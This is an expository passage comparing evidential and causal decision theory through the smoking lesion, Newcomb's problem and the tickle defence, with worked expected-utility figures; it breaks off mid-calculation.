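# Evidential and Causal Decision Theory in Repeated Play: Does a Correlation Survive the Discovery of Its Common Cause?

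## The two theories and the smoking lesion

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent chooses when she is unsure what will happen. In both, she picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of each outcome conditional on her performing the act, while CDT considers only what the act would cause. The two usually rank acts the same way, because an act is usually evidence for an outcome only to the extent that it helps cause it. The rankings can differ when an act and a bad outcome have a common cause. An agent who follows EDT may then give up a harmless pleasure because indulging in it would be evidence of the bad outcome.

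The standard case imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose a smoker who has been abstaining learns this. Whether she keeps abstaining, returns to smoking, or alternates between the two as her own behaviour changes the evidence depends on whether smoking and cancer remain correlated in her own probabilities after she learns why they are correlated.

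### V and U

The notation goes back to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated two quantities that earlier writers had run together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* sets them out, V is an act's value as news and U is its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. For an act A and a set of states S₁, S₂, … of which exactly one obtains,

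V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ)

where u is the utility of the outcome and P(Sᵢ | A), the probability of the state given the act, is P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). An evidential agent maximizes V.

For U, Gibbard and Harper put the probability of a counterfactual in place of P(Sᵢ | A): how likely is it that if she were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain? Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later reached the same verdicts in the usual cases without counterfactuals, by building the causal facts into the states. Let K₁, K₂, … be the possible ways things might stand with everything the agent cannot influence. Then

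U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ)

and where a given K leaves the outcome open, u(A & K) is itself an average over the outcomes that might follow from doing A in K. The difference from V lies in the weights. P(Kᵢ) is the same whichever act she is considering, since nothing she does can alter K. In V the weights may shift from one act to the next, because her act can be evidence about things it does not touch.

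V is attractive for two reasons. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that conditional probability is far better understood than causal influence, which an agent must grasp before she can write down the states for U. V also stays the same however the states are divided, as long as each state together with the act settles everything she cares about. Critics object that an agent who maximizes V aims at the wrong thing. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) called maximizing V "an irrational policy of managing the news".

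### Common causes and screening off

Two events A and B correlate when they happen together more often than they would by chance, that is, when P(A & B) > P(A) · P(B). In a book published posthumously in 1956, Hans Reichenbach proposed that whenever two events correlate and neither causes the other, an earlier event C causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists his four conditions on C: C makes A more likely, C makes B more likely, A and B are independent given that C happened, and A and B are independent given that C did not happen.

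Reichenbach called that independence "screening off". X screens off A from B if, once one knows X, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. In the standard example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, and both are effects of a drop in air pressure. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing about the storm by looking at the barometer. If the barometer is broken and the mercury stays up, the storm is still just as likely.

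If two separate factors each produce both A and B, knowing whether one of them occurred still leaves any correlation the other creates. Screening off the correlation also requires knowing whether C happened, not just that such a cause exists. The smoker in the lesion problem knows that the lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but not whether the lesion is present.

### The smoking lesion problem

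In the real world, smoking causes lung cancer. The CDC's *Lung Cancer Risk Factors* links cigarette smoking to about 80 per cent of lung cancer deaths in the United States, and reports that smokers are 15 to 30 times more likely than non-smokers to get the disease or die of it. According to AACR's *A Reminder*, the Surgeon General's report of 1964 established the causal link. In the 1950s, tobacco companies worried about sales had promoted the story that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Philosophers kept this story as a thought experiment after scientists had rejected it. *Rational Decision Theory*, a 1983 dissertation, lists it as "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to maximizing V.

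*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of the smoking lesion taken from Skyrms. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of its carriers a fatal lung cancer, which only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get. Smoking itself does not cause the cancer. The agent must decide whether to smoke. She cannot observe whether she has the lesion, and she would enjoy smoking either way.

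Less extreme numbers make the reasoning easier to follow and let the correlation shrink gradually. The figures here are illustrative and not based on medical data. A fifth of people have the lesion, which influences smoking through craving. Among carriers, 80 per cent crave cigarettes, compared with 20 per cent of non-carriers. People who crave cigarettes smoke with probability 0.9, and people who don't smoke with probability 0.1. Whether or not they smoke, 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers get cancer. Cancer reduces utility by 100 units. Smoking adds 5 units for everyone, so people with a craving feel a stronger urge to smoke but don't enjoy it more.

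The probability of smoking is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for a carrier and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for a non-carrier. The share of smokers in the population is therefore 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.356, and the share of abstainers is 0.644.

Now turn the probabilities round, to see what smoking indicates about the lesion:

- P(lesion | smoke) = 0.148 / 0.356 = 0.416
- P(lesion | abstain) = 0.052 / 0.644 = 0.081

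Most smokers do not have the lesion, but a smoker is about five times as likely to have it as an abstainer. The cancer probabilities follow:

- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.416 × 0.9 + 0.584 × 0.1 = 0.433
- P(cancer | abstain) = 0.081 × 0.9 + 0.919 × 0.1 = 0.165

The lesion meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions. It raises the probability of smoking from 0.26 to 0.74 and of cancer from 0.1 to 0.9. Among carriers, smokers and abstainers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among non-carriers.

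Suppose the agent takes these frequencies as her own probabilities, treating herself as a random member of the population. (She can presumably feel whether she has a craving, and the tickle defence of EDT starts from that fact.) Then

- V(smoke) = 5 − 100 × 0.433 = −38.3
- V(abstain) = −100 × 0.165 = −16.5

and as an evidential agent she abstains, by a wide margin. A causal agent reasons from the overall cancer rate, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, since her smoking cannot move it:

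- U(smoke) = 5 − 26 = −21
- U(abstain) = −26

She smokes. The two calculations are easier to compare on one grid, which gives the expected utility of each act for a carrier and a non-carrier.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −85 | −5 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 |

Smoking is better by 5 in each column. U weights the columns 0.2 and 0.8 in both rows, so smoking's U is also higher by 5. V weights them 0.416 and 0.584 in the top row, and 0.081 and 0.919 in the bottom row. The evidential agent agrees with every number in the grid, but she abstains because smoking would be a sign that she is in the left-hand column.

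To a causal agent, abstaining looks like giving up a benefit for reassurance. If every smoker quit tomorrow, 26 people in 100 would still get cancer, and each former smoker would be 5 units worse off. A doctor who had seen the agent's scan and wanted the best for her would tell her to smoke whether or not it showed the lesion.

How strong must the correlation be for an evidential agent to abstain? Call the probability of cancer given smoking minus the probability of cancer given abstaining, by her own lights, the cancer gap. Subtracting one V from the other gives

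V(abstain) − V(smoke) = 100 × (cancer gap) − 5

so she abstains exactly when the cancer gap exceeds 0.05. In the example it is 0.268, more than five times what is needed. And since the lesion makes a difference of 0.8 to the chance of cancer, the gap is always 0.8 times the difference between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | abstain). If those two probabilities come within 0.0625 of each other, smoking wins.

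That threshold does not depend on causation. If smoking did cause cancer at the rates of 0.433 and 0.165, V would be exactly the same, which is why *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* remarks that the tobacco companies' story should have made no difference to an evidential smoker. The gap "by her own lights" is the gap in her probabilities when she chooses, so population statistics bear on her choice only so far as she has reason to think they describe her.

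### Newcomb's problem

The dispute between the two theories began with a stranger case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what she will do, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed she would take that box alone.

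| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor guessed, and the agent's choice cannot change the guess, so a causal agent takes both. An evidential agent treats taking only one box as strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time and utility is proportional to money, one-boxing has a V of 950,000 and two-boxing a V of 51,000. V favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, because the $1,000 given up is only a thousandth of the prize.

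Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. Something the agent cannot now affect determines whether she gets a large good, and she must decide whether to take a small good when taking it is evidence that she won't get the large one. Yet many people who think it silly to give up harmless cigarettes are drawn to one-boxing, if only because one-boxers end up rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports causal decision theorists' reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that one-boxers' wealth does not make their choice sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that reply. They defend a third theory, on which an agent should take one box and also smoke, because the predictor models her reasoning and the lesion does not.

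### What "repeated" can mean

An evidential smoker might revisit her choice in several quite different ways.

An agent may reconsider before she acts even once, because her own leanings are evidence about her and can change her probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with three boxes and a predictor. A causal agent who starts out thinking all three predictions equally likely expects about £103 from the red box and £100 from each of the others. But once she leans towards red, she should expect that the predictor foresaw this, in which case the green box holds £130 and the red box £120. An evidential smoker can reconsider in a similar way if leaning towards a cigarette is already evidence about whether she has the lesion.

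Repeated play can also involve new agents who each choose once, after seeing the results of earlier rounds. For example, one generation smokes or abstains, and the next reads the cancer figures before deciding. The open question is whether statistics from people who smoked out of craving still hold for people who decide by calculating V.

One agent may also face the same choice many times, as a real smoker does every morning. She has the lesion on all of those mornings or on none of them, and her earlier choices are part of her evidence about whether she has it.

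Yudkowsky and Soares use repetition somewhat differently. They compare agents by how well they would do on average if they faced a dilemma repeatedly and nobody learned anything between trials. By this measure, abstaining in the example above loses 5 units per trial and prevents no cancers.

The two theories need not disagree in repeated Newcomb games where today's act influences tomorrow's stakes. If a predictor fills Thursday's box by looking at what the agent took on Wednesday, then leaving $1,000 behind on Wednesday helps to cause $1 million on Thursday, and a causal agent has an ordinary reason to do it. Nor need they disagree about a single game if the agent can act early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, in force before the predictor makes the prediction, and one never to smoke, in force before the cancer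 spreads. She would accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and decline the second because it would not improve her chances of survival.

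## What the discovery of a common cause changes

Before the smoker learns about the lesion, she knows only that 43.3 per cent of smokers and 16.5 per cent of abstainers get cancer. She takes this to mean that smoking causes cancer. On both theories she should then abstain, because U and V are both −38.3 for smoking and −16.5 for abstaining. She then learns that the lesion causes both smoking and cancer and that cigarettes are harmless, but she does not learn whether she has the lesion.

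If she follows CDT, she goes back to smoking at once. Her U for smoking is now −21 and her U for abstaining −26. She doesn't even need to be certain of the news. Let c be the probability she still gives to the old story, on which smoking causes cancer at the rates she knows. Then

U(abstain) − U(smoke) = 26.8c − 5

and smoking wins once c drops below 0.187. So a causal agent returns to cigarettes when she is a little over 81 per cent sure that they are harmless.

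If she follows EDT, she keeps abstaining after the news, because V is the same whichever story is true and so does not depend on c. Explaining a correlation does not remove it. People who learn about air pressure, for example, still expect a storm when the barometer falls. The agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's version knows the explanation from the start, and if she follows EDT she still picks "the more auspicious option".

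### Structure, status and route

Besides the causal structure, a smoker could discover whether she has the lesion or how it causes people to smoke.

Learning her own lesion status changes V immediately. The cancer gap falls to zero, and she smokes whether or not she is a carrier. But she has to be almost certain. With the smoking rates in the example (0.74 for carriers and 0.26 for everyone else), the gap stays above 0.05 unless her probability of having the lesion is below about 0.0265 or above about 0.9735. A scan that is correct for 90 per cent of carriers and 90 per cent of non-carriers would not be accurate enough. A negative result would lower her probability from 0.2 to 0.027, which is just above the lower threshold, so she would still abstain.

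In the example the lesion works through craving. Learning this does not change V, because the figures of 0.74 and 0.26 already average over people who crave cigarettes and people who don't. But it does tell her to check for a craving, which, unlike the lesion, she may be able to feel. A forum post, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, argues that the problem is underspecified until someone says how the gene acts. If it acts only through the agent's preferences, and she knows her preferences, then deciding to smoke gives her no further evidence about the gene. If it tilted her judgement in some way she could not notice, knowing how it acts would not help her.

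### The chewing-gum studies

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replaces smoking with chewing gum, because people who reason about a familiar subject often go by common sense and ignore the premises. In his story, a first study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 per cent of people who don't. The researchers wonder if all that saliva wears away the throat's defences. Then a second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and reports these death rates:

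| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

Gum protects both carriers and non-carriers against abscesses. A test-tube experiment supports this by showing that saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that cause them. The researchers now suggest that natural selection has given carriers, who are prone to abscesses, a taste for gum.

The two sets of figures don't quite fit together. Chewers as a group are some mixture of carriers and non-carriers, so their death rate must lie between 8 and 89 per cent, and it can't be 90. For the same reason the rate among non-chewers can't be below 11 per cent. Each total is off by at least a point, which does no harm to the argument, but anyone who wants exact totals has to supply the missing proportions. If a is the share of chewers who carry the gene and b the share of non-chewers, then

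- P(death | chew) = 0.08 + 0.81a
- P(death | don't chew) = 0.11 + 0.88b

Suppose 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of non-chewers are carriers. The rates would then be about 85 and 15 per cent, close to what the first study found.

After the first study, an evidential agent who would rather live than chew gum avoids it, and so does a causal agent who believes the guess about saliva. After the second study, the causal agent decides to chew. She uses the same probability of carrying the gene, g, whether she chews or not, so she calculates that chewing lowers her risk of death by 0.03 + 0.07g, or between 3 and 10 percentage points. The evidential agent uses the proportion of carriers among chewers, a, to calculate her risk if she chews, and the proportion among non-chewers, b, to calculate her risk if she doesn't. The results are 85 per cent and 15 per cent, so she still avoids gum. With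 b at 5 per cent, she would avoid it as long as a was more than about 9 per cent.

This is a worse result for EDT than the smoking case, where the agent gave up only a small pleasure. Here she turns down a treatment because the people who take it are mostly the people who need it. Yudkowsky says only that EDT behaves this way at first sight, and he goes on to discuss the tickle defence. He also points out that a friend would be alarmed to hear that you had taken up gum.

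### Beliefs about smokers and beliefs about oneself

The friend is right to be alarmed, because all she knows is that somebody has started chewing gum and that most people who chew gum carry the gene. Does the chewer have to reason about herself in the same way?

Ellery Eells, who defended EDT against such cases in the 1980s, thought that a correlation in the population need not carry over to an agent's beliefs about herself. He distinguished her beliefs about a person picked at random from her beliefs about herself as the one making this decision, and V is calculated from the latter. The smoker may be certain that 43.3 per cent of smokers and 16.5 per cent of abstainers get cancer, and still think her own chance is the same whether or not she smokes. These beliefs are consistent because her probabilities should reflect everything she knows, and she knows much more about herself than that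 she belongs to the population.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a discussion of Newcomb's problem, the statistician Neal (2026) makes the same separation in symbols. Prₒ stands for the probabilities of an outside observer who goes by past frequencies, and Prₛ for those of the person deciding, given all her background knowledge B. B can include a headache, a hatred of her decision theory course, or a first inclination towards one of the options. The predictor's success rate belongs to Prₒ. To get the usual Newcomb problem, Neal must add the condition that nothing in B should change the person's estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right about her. People who present the smoking lesion seldom add such a condition. They treat the statistics as the agent's own probabilities, as in the calculation that gave V as −38.3 and −16.5.

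So the smoker can differ from the statistics, but that does not yet show that she does, or by how much. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* briefly quotes a further argument from Eells, that EDT gives the right advice to an agent who properly "monitors" her deliberation, for instance by knowing her own beliefs and desires. But some philosophers think the smoker can ignore the statistics without introspecting.

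### Whether a choice can be evidence about its own causes

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that someone deciding what to do can't treat her choice as evidence of what has already happened. Other people can, and so can she when she looks back on it later. But while she is deciding, the choice is hers to settle, and she works out only what will follow from it. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* calls this the Ramsey Thesis and takes the title of its last chapter from the remark.

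If Ramsey is right, the discovery of the common cause changes V after all. While the smoker believed that cigarettes cause cancer, she could treat smoking as a sign of future illness, which Ramsey allows. Once she knows that smoking and cancer are linked only through a lesion she already has or lacks, the link runs through her past, and on Ramsey's view the lesion has a probability of 0.2 and cancer a probability of 0.26 whichever act she considers. V becomes −21 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, the same values as U, so the evidential agent starts smoking at the same point as the causal agent.

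One argument for the thesis is that an agent can't sensibly hold a probability for an act while she is deciding whether to do it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Without a value for P(smoke), the quotient that defines P(lesion | smoke) has no value either. But the smoker needs P(lesion | smoke) to equal P(lesion | abstain), and the argument doesn't establish that. An evidential agent can take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the quotient, and the two may then still differ.

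The philosopher Huw Price bases the equality on the meaning of causation. Price and Liu ask, on the model of Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether it is rational to do A to get B because A causes B, or whether A causes B because doing A is a rational way to get B. Price gives the second answer, which puts the agent's perspective first. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he compares causation with chance. Someone who thinks that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads ought, in normal circumstances, to be 50 per cent confident of heads, and David Lewis held that nothing counts as chance unless it guides belief in this way. Price proposes that beliefs about causes guide the conditional probabilities in V in the same way. A smoker who believes that smoking has no influence on cancer must then treat cancer as equally likely whether or not she smokes.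 If she kept the probabilities at 0.433 and 0.165 while deliberating, she would in effect be treating smoking as a way of bringing about cancer.

Price accordingly sides with causal theorists in realistic cases, and says that evidential theorists should too. He still one-boxes in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, where he would say that causation itself is strange. He expects the objection that he has merely redefined "cause", and this objection has some force in the smoker's case, where geneticists established that smoking is harmless by studying other people. If what counts as a cause depends partly on the perspective of the person deciding, the smoker still has to ask whether what the geneticists established is also what fixes her probabilities.

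### Conditioning and intervening

Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek reached a similar conclusion from statistics. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, they argue that much of the disagreement over Newcomb-like problems comes from confusing the supposition that an event E happens with the supposition that someone takes an action I to bring E about.

Conditioning on smoking means supposing that a person smokes for the usual reasons. Those reasons include the lesion, so her probability of having it rises to 0.416. Intervening means making her smoke by some means unrelated to the lesion. If experimenters paid a random half of the population to smoke and the other half to abstain, and everyone complied, a fifth of each half would have the lesion and 26 per cent of each half would get cancer. In a diagram with arrows from lesion to craving, from craving to smoking and from lesion to cancer, the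 experiment deletes only the arrow into smoking. Statisticians write the probability of cancer among those paid to smoke as P(cancer | do(smoke)), which here equals P(cancer | do(abstain)).

*Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, a blog essay critical of the proposal, explains that it lets both camps calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities. They then disagree only about whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. If the smoker thinks hers does, she calculates an expected utility of −21 for smoking and −26 for not smoking, so she smokes. She may still be able to use EDT's formula, since Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention are themselves a kind of conditional probability.

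The essay's first objection is that a genuine choice need not be an intervention. An intervention needs a source independent of the common cause, and there may be none. A robot still has decisions to make even if its program and inputs fully determine what it does. Even where an independent source exists, the agent may not control it. Random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles, for example, could count as interventions in the technical sense. The smoker would need reason to think that her decision comes from some part of her that the lesion doesn't affect. Learning that the lesion makes people smoke gives her little reason to think so, since those people presumably also felt that they were choosing.

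Another objection, which the essay credits to Reuben Stern, applies even when the act is an intervention. Suppose an agent gives two hypotheses equal probability. On the first, the chance that she intervenes and the chance of the outcome are both 0.9; on the second, both are 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on each hypothesis. But intervening is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 0.9, so the probability of the outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A smoker who is unsure of the underlying rates could therefore find a correlation in her own probabilities even after deleting the arrow.

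### Why she should be an exception

The natural objection is that the smoker is wrongly treating herself as an exception to the correlation. Many smokers before her must also have thought they were choosing freely. A contributor to the forum thread *The Smoking Lesion* gives an extreme case in which everyone who ever smoked had the lesion and nobody who abstained had it, even among people who knew all about it. If you have the lesion, the contributor says, then "some combination of logic, rationalisation or impulse" will get you to smoke. The lesion might work partly by leading you to accept an elegant argument that your choice is independent of it.

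To illustrate how confident the evidential agent must be that she is an exception, let q be the probability that her choice depends on the lesion in the way other people's choices do, and 1 − q the probability that it is independent of the lesion. If she is equally likely to smoke in both cases, the cancer gap is 0.268q, and she smokes only if q is below 0.187. She therefore has to be over 81 per cent sure that her choice is independent of the lesion, even if she is certain that cigarettes are harmless. The causal agent faced the same threshold at the start, but for the belief that cigarettes are harmless.

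She can reply that the statistics may not apply to her. They come from a population in which most people with a craving smoke and few others do. She is deciding by comparing expected utilities, and nobody has counted the people who decide that way separately. It is ordinary good practice to prefer figures for a narrower group one belongs to, as when a man who doesn't drive ignores the accident rate for drivers. The reply fails in the forum example only because someone has already checked the narrower group and found the same correlation there. Nobody has done that in the original problem, so she would have to find out how far past smokers resemble her.

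A follower of Ramsey can instead deny that she is claiming an exemption. On her view, anyone else can apply the statistics to her in full, and so can she, except while she is deciding. Oddly, this means that before she chooses, she puts her chance of cancer at 26 per cent whether or not she smokes, yet she knows that an hour after smoking she will treat the cigarette as evidence and put the chance at 43.3 per cent, having learned nothing except what she did.

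A bookmaker could make money out of this. Before she chooses, he buys from her for $26 a ticket that pays $100 if she gets cancer, with the deal void unless she smokes. Once she has smoked, she values the ticket at $43.30 and buys it back at that price, losing $17.30 whether or not she falls ill. If she abstains, he can take $9.50 from her by selling her a ticket for $26 beforehand and buying it back when she values it at $16.50. (Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Ahmed has a section on them in his chapter on the Ramsey Thesis.) She avoids the loss if her choice is independent of the lesion, because 26 per cent is then still the right figure after she chooses. But that independence is a factual claim about her, and she needs evidence for it.

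### Holding the lesion fixed

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes naive from sophisticated evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent who follows naive EDT takes the correlation between smoking and cancer in an observational study at face value, ignores what she knows about its causes, and doesn't smoke. Under sophisticated EDT, she conditions on confounders, variables that produce a correlation between an act and an outcome without the act causing the outcome. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the gene screens off smoking from cancer, and she may as well smoke.

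But she doesn't know whether she has the gene, so she has to average the chance of cancer for carriers with the chance for non-carriers, and the answer depends on the weights. If the weights change with the act, she is still calculating V. If she uses the same weights for both acts, she is calculating U. An evidential agent who holds an unknown lesion "fixed" in this way has switched to CDT without saying so. *Egan and Agents* openly recommends something close to this. When an act and a state correlate but neither causes the other, the agent is to calculate V using two equal "fictive" conditional credences.

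Vassend doubts that conditioning on confounders can always reproduce CDT's reasoning. Suppose a computer works most of the time and its owner has no technical skill. Leaving it alone makes no difference to how well it runs, and tinkering makes it worse. EDT can't accommodate both claims. This is easy to see if the owner has probabilities for her own acts. Her overall probability that the computer works is then a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If the probability given tinkering is below that average, the probability given leaving it alone must be above it, as though doing nothing helped. She would still leave the computer alone, so the objection is to the reasoning that leads her to do so.

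The smoker can stay within EDT by conditioning on something she has observed. Vassend mentions Eells's candidate, a "tickle" for a cigarette. The tickle lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so if she knows whether she feels it, she can screen off smoking from cancer without a gene test.

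## Knowing one's own desires: the tickle defence

Many philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem reject EDT because it seems to recommend taking only one. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells agreed that taking both is right but claimed that EDT recommends it too. He made the same claim about the medical cases modelled on Newcomb's problem. If he was right, a smoker who follows EDT and learns about the lesion goes back to smoking, just as one who follows CDT does, and she needs no special causal probabilities to reach that decision.

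### Eells's argument

Applied to the smoker, the argument runs as follows.

1. The lesion can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which smoking comes out best.
2. She believes that this is how the lesion works.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. So once she has taken them into account, her smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion.
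5. Smoking has no connection with cancer except through the lesion, so it tells her nothing more about cancer either.
6. Cancer is then equally likely whichever act she considers, and V ranks the acts as U does.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the middle of the argument in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion works only through T, then carriers and non-carriers who share T are equally likely to smoke:

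P(smoke | T & lesion) = P(smoke | T & no lesion)

Independence is symmetrical, so smoking can't help to tell the carriers from the non-carriers:

P(lesion | T & smoke) = P(lesion | T & abstain)

This second equation requires both acts to have nonzero probability given T. An agent who is certain of T already has these as her own probabilities.

The step from the lesion to cancer relies on Reichenbach's idea that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. Some philosophers doubt that common causes always do this. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober, 1986) defends EDT without assuming that they do.

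The opening premise is an idealization. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) summarizes it as the view that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation. A lesion might instead alter her decision rule, but Eells set this possibility aside because he thought she would expect her training and genetic make-up to outweigh any such influence.

The argument gets its name from a simpler case, in which someone facing Newcomb's two boxes feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this example to show that once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money, and she may as well take both boxes. Few decisions come with such a signal, but Eells proposed that a sophisticated agent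 always has a substitute: her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle.

The craving in the running example is only a tickle, since it doesn't affect how much the smoker enjoys cigarettes. The example would involve a metatickle if the lesion changed how much people liked cigarettes, so that most carriers valued smoking at 5 and most non-carriers at −5. The smoker would then learn from her own preferences what she now learns from the craving.

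### The smoker who knows she craves

Take 1,000 people from the example. Of the 200 carriers, 160 crave cigarettes, and so do 160 of the 800 non-carriers. A person who craves cigarettes therefore has the lesion with probability 0.5. Among the craving carriers 144 smoke, and among the craving non-carriers 144 smoke, so smoking is no guide to which group a craver belongs to. Her probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever she does, and

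- V(smoke) = 5 − 50 = −45
- V(abstain) = −50

She smokes, and so does an evidential agent who knows that she has no craving. The second agent's probability of the lesion is 40 / 680 = 0.059 and her probability of cancer is 0.147, so her expected utility is −9.7 for smoking and −14.7 for abstaining.

Abstaining looked much better before she took the craving into account because the abstainers' low cancer rate of 16.5 per cent mostly reflects people who never felt the urge. Only 32 of the 644 abstainers crave cigarettes. A craver who abstains belongs to that group of 32, half of whom get cancer.

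The craving is bad news, because it raises her chance of cancer from 26 to 50 per cent. But she has this news before she chooses, and abstaining won't lower that chance.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Sobel objected that even where EDT gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reasons. He might have had in mind a case like the smoker's. She knows that cigarettes are harmless, but she would have gone on abstaining if she had not noticed her craving.

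### Jeffrey and ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, had his own version of the defence, which made no use of common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. By then she knows what she is about to do, so actually doing it should tell her very little. (How her beliefs change on the way there is a separate matter.)

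Jeffrey turned this idea into a rule. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent will finally choose it, it is at least as good as every alternative. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel quotes the advice to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the definition exact. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities that the states would have if she learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable when U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. For a smoker who doesn't know whether she craves, the values are these:

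| | Supposing she will smoke | Supposing she will abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −38.3 | −11.5 |
| Abstain | −43.3 | −16.5 |

The probability of cancer is fixed within each column, at 0.433 on the left and 0.165 on the right. Ranking the options by V means comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one, which favours abstaining. Ratifiability depends on comparisons within a column. Smoking does better in the left column, so it is ratifiable. It also does better in the right column, so someone who expected to abstain would prefer to smoke, and abstaining is therefore not ratifiable.

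So ratifiability recommends that she smoke after all, without requiring any introspection about cravings. But it replaces EDT's rule instead of defending it, and Skyrms's definition requires her to identify states that her acts don't influence, which is a causal judgement. Jeffrey wanted to avoid causal notions, so his version added only a distinction between deciding to do something and doing it. Under his version, the smoker has to ask what smoking would indicate if she had decided to abstain.

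That depends on how she might slip. If she would smoke only through absent-mindedness, the slip is no evidence of the lesion, and abstaining is still not ratifiable. If she would smoke only because a craving overcame her, the slip would show that she has the craving, and her probability of cancer would be 0.5. Smoking after deciding to abstain would then be worth −45, against roughly −16.5 for abstaining as planned, so abstaining would be ratifiable.

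The philosopher Bas van Fraassen found the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two separated prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose that anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too. Then a failure to confess is still good news about the other prisoner, and confessing is not ratifiable. By 1983 Jeffrey had accepted that his rule did not cover every case. Sobel thinks van Fraassen's story is far-fetched, because what stops people from carrying out a decision is mostly accidents, such as strokes, which rarely strike two prisoners together. Cravings are a much more ordinary cause of slips.

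Sobel's own counterexample counts against both Eells and Jeffrey. A cinema-goer badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that a subliminal message flashes on the screen exactly when there is popcorn, and that she will go to buy some only if the message moves her. Going is then a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, so going has the higher V, although she is nearly sure that the trip would be wasted.

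Deliberating longer doesn't help her. The more she leans towards going, the more confident she becomes that there is popcorn. Her acts may end up independent of the popcorn, as Eells hoped, but only because she has convinced herself that it is there. Jeffrey's rule doesn't help her either, since going is ratifiable and staying put is not.

The smoker doesn't face this problem. Going for popcorn is better only if there is some, whereas smoking is better by 5 units with or without the lesion. Once her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion, smoking has the higher V, whatever probability she then assigns to the lesion.

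### How well she must know herself

So far the smoker has been certain whether she has a craving. But people misread their own urges, and a small chance of error brings back much of the correlation. Let q now be the probability that her sense of craving is right, whether or not she has one. Assume that her mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion or with whether she smokes, and that she is as likely to smoke when she has a craving as other people who have one, and as likely to smoke when she has none as other people without one.

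Suppose she feels a craving. Since 32 per cent of people have one, the odds that hers is real are

r = (0.32 / 0.68) × q / (1 − q)

A person with a craving is nine times as likely to smoke as a person without one, and a ninth as likely to abstain. So smoking multiplies the odds by 9 and abstaining divides them by 9:

- P(craving | feels one, smokes) = 9r / (9r + 1)
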